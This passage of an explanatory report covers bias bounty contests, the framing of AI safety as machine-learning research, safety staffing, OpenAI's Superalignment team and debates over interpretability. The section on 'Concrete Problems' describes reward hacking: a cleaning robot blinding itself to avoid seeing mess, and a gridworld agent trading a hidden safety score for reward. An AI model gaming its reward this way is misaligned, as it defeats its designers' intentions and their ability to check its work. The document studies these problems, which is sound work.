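| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | Build a model that labels artificial faces by skin tone, gender and age | $16,000 | Kucenko and colleagues found no announcement of winners |
| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Find biased answers from a language model, with no coding required | $24,000 | The winner, a security professional, found discrimination against pregnant women |
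| Humane Intelligence, 2024, first contest | Find gaps in test data or predict which requests lead to harmful answers | $9,900 | Winners included engineers, data scientists and a technology policy specialist |
| Humane Intelligence, second contest | Detect extremist images | $10,000 | Winners had quantitative backgrounds |
| Humane Intelligence, third contest | Recommend sites for planting trees in India | $10,000 | Seven winners, some from ecology and sustainable development |

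Humane Intelligence is a non-profit that Chowdhury led until 2025. Its three contests gave entrants datasets instead of a company's working model, so entrants had no product to repair. The contests resembled ordinary data-science competitions on socially useful subjects. That format may attract engineers, but it has little to do with the bias testing an employer needs.

Humane Intelligence closed its last self-hosted bounty in November 2025 and moved the programme to Zindi, a competition website. The reasons it gives on its *Programs and services* page include lower costs and more participants without advanced degrees. Entrants in Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026), which ran from August to October, measured whether open maps leave out roads and buildings in American communities at risk from fire, heat or drought. About a month before it opened, 187 people had joined.

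Every entry received a scorecard showing how the gaps differed between, for example, tribal and other land. But the scorecard did not affect the ranking, which depended on how closely an entry matched the organisers' own estimates. Although the organisers were devoted to fairness, they offered a first prize of $4,500 for modelling and only $500 for the best documentation.

Other recent contests have focused on safety in Africa. The mobile-industry group GSMA and Zindi launched one on African language models in March 2026, according to Citizen Digital's *GSMA and Zindi launch African AI Safety Challenge to shape global standards* (2026). The contest offered $5,000 and asked entrants to classify the failures they found so that developers could reuse the results as a test.

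### Paying for repairs

The Algorithmic Justice League argues that companies need "digestive systems" to assess and act on what outsiders report. Without them, a contest just produces a longer list of problems. Contests can also pay people to fix problems as well as find them. The US health agency NCATS did this in its *Bias Detection Tools in Health Care Challenge*, which asked for tools to detect and correct bias.

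Globus-Harris and colleagues, whose work Kucenko and colleagues summarise, designed a bounty in which every valid entry improves the model. Entrants submit a group of people for whom the model does badly, together with a better model for that group, and the organisers check each entry on held-out data. The company then uses the new model for that group and keeps the old one for everyone else. Suppose people over 60 make up a tenth of users, and the original model is wrong for 30% of them and the new one for 20%. Switching models for that group lowers the overall error rate by one percentage point (0.1 × 10) without changing anyone else's results.

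In a trial with 83 students in 36 teams, those who combined their own analysis with automatic searches did better than those who relied on algorithms alone. This format would suit an engineer who wants a technical challenge, but it can't repair a model if the data leaves people out. It can also repeat the flaw in Twitter's scoring. If the payment depends on the size of the group as well as the improvement, helping a group with a hundredth of the users pays a tenth as much as making the same improvement for people over 60.

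### Who enters, and who pays

Like open-source programmers, contest entrants chose the work, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of how an engineer who skips the fairness section of a template would feel about such work. Contests also offer prizes, reputation and interesting work together, which makes it hard to tell what motivated people. McGregor and colleagues report that some participants wanted a better standing on Bugcrowd's platform, which gives access to other paid work. The low prizes suggest that most people came for something other than money, which could have been the fun of breaking things, the company of other hackers, or concern about harm.

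There is also little evidence that contests bring new people into the field. Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners already had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI. Colin Shea-Blymyer, one of the winners at DEF CON in 2024, was a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The clearest examples of people who stayed in the field are organisers. Members of Twitter's team later founded Bias Buccaneers, and Chowdhury went on to run Humane Intelligence.

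Companies have shown less enthusiasm for bias bounties than hackers have. The research firm Forrester predicted that many major companies would offer them in 2022. By late 2024, Kucenko and colleagues could find only one company, Twitter, that had run one on its own AI tool, and Twitter had mostly retired that model before the contest.

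## AI safety presented as a machine-learning research problem

AI safety is work to keep AI systems, especially the most capable ones, from causing serious harm or acting against their developers' intentions. Researchers in the field have tried to persuade technical people to spend whole careers on it, rather than the few days a public contest asks for, by presenting a worry about future machines as a set of research problems. No other concern about AI has been presented as research on this scale, though funding, jobs and much better models also arrived over the same years.

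### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Before 2016, much of the public discussion of AI accidents was about superintelligence, meaning machines far cleverer than people. Some critics found this discussion speculative and imprecise. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought it more productive to "frame accident risk in terms of practical (though often quite general) issues" with current methods. The six researchers, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, contrasted this approach with the more philosophical work of groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.

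They chose five problems that researchers could start experimenting on straight away, and illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone like a sweet wrapper, because nobody can check every decision |
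| Safe exploration | Try out a new way of mopping and put the wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

The first problem shows how a vague worry becomes a technical one. Suppose the robot earns points only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. Its designer can take away points for broken vases, but the robot may then scratch a wall or short out a socket, and she can't list everything it should leave alone. So she might take away points for any change to the room:

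score = points for the task − w × d(room now, room at the start)

Here d measures how different the two states of the room are, and w sets how much that matters. But the robot also loses points for changes other people make, so if a person moves a chair, it has a reason to move it back. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still. That solves the chair problem, but standing still can be harmful, for example if the robot is already carrying something heavy. She also has to choose d. A spinning fan counts as either constantly changing or always the same, depending on how she describes the room to the robot.

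Amodei and colleagues argued against treating a broken vase as just a mistake in one robot's instructions, to be fixed by that robot's designer. Painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a solution for one might work for the other. Supporters of a technical framing want a similarly general approach to fairness, which would turn a long list of small repairs into a problem worth a researcher's time.

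The paper also proposed experiments, including a toy world in which a program moves a block around obstacles that it hasn't been told to avoid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) provided a similar environment based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The program earns reward only for reaching a goal. A separate score, hidden from the program, subtracts five points if it leaves a box against a wall and ten if it leaves the box in a corner, where it can't be moved again. If each step reduces the reward by one point and pushing the box into the corner saves two steps, the program gains two points of reward while its hidden score falls by eight. Researchers could now compare methods by their scores, as they do in the rest of machine learning.

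The engineer in the hiring audit, who reweighted an outdated sample, would recognize distributional shift. Reweighting was routine for her, but Amodei and colleagues treat it as only one step towards solving an open problem, because a robot or speech system may meet conditions unlike anything in its training.

Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021) updated the list for much larger models. Schulman and Steinhardt had also worked on the 2016 paper. The later paper describes four areas as ready for research: making models withstand attacks and rare events, monitoring them for hidden faults, building human values into them, and using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. For each, it explains why the problem matters and suggests research projects.

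Hendrycks and colleagues did not expect companies to solve these problems unprompted. They cited Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors. Two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. Strict safety rules usually come only after such a disaster. They argued that a larger research community would make safe systems cheaper to build and give regulators solutions they could require.

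### Which arguments machine-learning researchers like

A pilot survey in 2022 tested whether researchers prefer AI safety presented as a machine-learning problem. It sampled authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences, and 28 of them read or watched several introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one. They preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers to more philosophical material. Blog posts by Steinhardt ranked first, while essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith ranked last, although many people already in AI safety admired them. Participants complained about speculation, an emphasis on fear and a lack of empirical evidence.

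The survey supports presenting AI safety technically, but the materials differed in content as well as style. Steinhardt's posts were mostly about how larger models behave in new ways, and did not explicitly argue that AI could destroy humanity. Researchers may have liked the posts because there was less to disagree with, and may also have trusted an author from their own field. The pilot also didn't require anyone to change jobs or give up time beyond the survey. A better test would present the same claim in two styles, under the same author's name, and record what readers worked on over the next year.

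Researchers can agree that safety matters without working on it themselves. In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two top conferences, a strong majority thought the field should prioritize AI safety research more. By one estimate, only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI safety full-time in 2022.

### More staff, and several reasons for it

The same analyst repeated the estimate in 2025 and found that the number had nearly tripled.

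| Full-time staff | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and other work | 100 | 500 |

These are rough counts of people at organisations known for safety work. They leave out many university researchers, and they include some people who spend part of their time on other subjects.

Technical research doubled, while the other work grew fivefold. If the technical framing had been the main attraction, technical research should have grown fastest. The other work grew faster partly because governments created jobs. The EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, neither of which existed in 2022, account for about 75 of the 400 people added outside technical research. The UK institute also accounts for about 50 of the 300 added technical staff.

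The timing of growth in technical staff doesn't show whether the 2016 paper, large language models or something else drew people into AI safety. The number of staff grew slowly until about 2020 and then much faster, but steady growth of 21% a year, the rate that best fits the estimates, would also look slow at first and fast later.

Applications to training programmes are a more direct measure of interest. MATS, the best-known of these, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. It accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 4% in summer 2025. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Three-quarters of the applicants chose empirical research as one of their subjects, and a fifth chose policy and strategy. This fits the idea that practical experiments attract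 people, but most of the places were also in empirical research, which 107 of the 126 people with offers had chosen.

MATS also offered participants $5,000 a month for autumn 2026, along with housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. For winter 2027, it raised the stipend to $6,400 and the computing budget to as much as $16,000 for technical subjects, twice the limit for non-technical ones. MATS reports that 80% of participants who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that its participants have helped write more than 150 papers. A student may apply to solve the problem, earn the stipend, publish, or get hired by a famous company. Most applicants probably have several of these motives, and application figures cannot separate them.

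Better models also made the technical description of AI safety more accurate. In 2016, researchers had to imagine the cleaning robot, but by 2023 they could run experiments on chatbots that misunderstood instructions and made things up. The new description and the better models may well have depended on each other, since a researcher needs both a defined problem and something to test it on. Fairness researchers have had working systems to test all along, so they would gain less from this combination.

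### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made the most direct appeal to technical people in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), which announced a new team to work out, within four years, how to get AI that is much smarter than people to follow human intentions. OpenAI called this "fundamentally a machine learning problem" and said it was tractable. It told people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment that this was their time to switch.

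In the announcement, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over four years. Researchers who study large models need many expensive chips, so the promise affected which experiments they could run. The leaders also had standing in the company, Ilya Sutskever as a co-founder and chief scientist and Jan Leike as head of alignment.

In an interview that summer, Leike said his appeal had succeeded partly because people were excited about the research problems. He also credited the announcement, which had shown that OpenAI was serious, and the success of ChatGPT, which had convinced people that the alignment problem was real.

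The team lasted ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Executives routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but it lacked the chips for more ambitious projects.

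One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% or 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest at the end. The New Yorker later reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would break the promise under the first two readings but not the third. A promise of resources is a much weaker incentive if nobody can tell whether the company is keeping it.

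In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever did not come back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its computing power. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortages then got worse, while another said they had existed from the start. All the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

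Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's "core priorities" and had "reached a breaking point" (CNN, 2024). He said his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and said that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They emphasized testing current models more than theories about future ones.

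OpenAI broke up the team of about 25 and moved its members to other research groups. Holmes's headline, *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, raises the possibility that researchers would achieve more in those groups than in a separate team, though Holmes also thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. Meta's Responsible AI specialists had gone through a similar change six months earlier. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers left, and Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures by that August, including that of Schulman, who co-wrote both lists of safety problems.

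Leike and Schulman both went to Anthropic, a rival AI company, to continue working on alignment. Their interest in the subject had not given them any power over OpenAI's chips. A talented engineer may change jobs because of an announcement and still be waiting a year later for permission to run her experiment.

OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of computing power even though its work sounded about as exciting as technical work can. This counts against the idea that responsible-AI teams lack resources mainly because their work sounds dull. But OpenAI is only one company, and the team might still have split up over the fight about the company's leadership even if it had received its full share of computing power.

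### Safety jobs at the laboratories in 2026

Safety work remains a small part of what the leading AI companies do. In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson described spending on safety jobs as "a rounding error" next to spending on making systems more powerful. Everyone in the industry whose job is to prevent catastrophic harm would fit on one transatlantic flight, according to Intelligibberish's summary of her column, *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026.

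The 2025 estimate put the number of technical safety staff at about 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. These outside guesses may well be far too low, since employees on other teams also do safety research. Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't match" much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". Someone considering a career at OpenAI would have trouble telling from this how much the company values safety work.

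The clearest reward for safety research is a job. Anthropic's fellowship gives engineers and researchers money and mentors for safety projects. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* reports that over 80% of the first group produced papers and more than 40% then joined the company full-time. Much less is public about their later careers, such as whether safety researchers get promoted as quickly as colleagues who make models more powerful.

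The field no longer seems short of interested people. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people were expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. Employers have trouble finding experienced researchers to supervise them, so convincing more beginners that the problems are fascinating would mostly add to the number waiting for positions.

AI safety also has grunt work, such as handling contracts, paying salaries and organising fellowships, and these jobs are among the hardest to fill. People in the field complain that researchers get more status and better pay than those who build and run its organisations. Many of these jobs attract hundreds of applicants, so dullness is a poor explanation for the vacancies. Employers say that hardly any applicants have the right mix of experience and knowledge of the field. Most fellowships select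 people for research skills. The field may have trained too few people for other work by presenting safety as a research problem.

### Whether interest leads to useful research

An appeal to curiosity can also draw people to the wrong research. Fahimi and colleagues found that fairness researchers favoured "doable" problems, and safety researchers face a similar temptation. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of research on attacks against image-recognition systems, much of which assumes that an attacker may change a picture only by a tiny amount. That assumption is easy to express as a formula, but a criminal trying to get malware past a detector doesn't care whether the malware closely resembles a harmless file. Such simplifications help researchers make progress, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise only against concentrating too much on any one.

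The longest argument of this kind is about interpretability, which means studying the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. Chris Olah, second author of the 2016 paper, helped establish the field. By 2025 it was one of the three largest areas of technical safety research by number of staff. The work is appealing because a researcher may be the first person to find the part of a model that recognises curves or keeps track of a name.

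In August 2023, the French researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He examined the ways interpretability research was supposed to make AI safer and found most of them weak. He argued that explaining small parts of a model did little to explain the whole, and that simpler methods could often answer the same practical question. A better understanding of models could also help companies make them more powerful. Segerie thought the research took up too much of the field's effort, though he did not want it to stop.

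Defenders replied that the subject was young and that early research often looks useless. They also argued that tests may not show why a model behaves as it does, so people need a way to look inside it. Dario Amodei, first author of the 2016 paper and now Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in an April 2025 essay. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and urged more scientists to work on it.

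Researchers at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular methods for interpreting models, on a practical task. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal numbers down into thousands of patterns, many of which people can name. The team used these patterns to recognise harmful requests from users, but a simple classifier trained directly on the internal numbers did better. In March 2025 the team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

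That December, Neel Nanda and colleagues on the same team said they had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. They now recommended a more pragmatic approach, which was to start from a problem that matters for safety, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a task with a clear result.

DeepMind's results support part of Segerie's critique, since researchers had spent years on a sophisticated method that performed worse than a basic one. But the results do not show that curiosity motivated the work, because the method had looked promising on other measures, and people who expected it to prevent disasters would also have worked on it. The results also do not make interpretability useless, since Karvonen and Marks used a fairly simple form of it to reduce bias in hiring decisions.

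Nanda and colleagues still encourage curiosity, but suggest that researchers explore for a limited time, in a setting likely to teach them something useful, and then test what they learned on a practical task. The judges at DEF CON in 2024 used prize money in much the same way, to move hackers from single tricks to systematic evidence.
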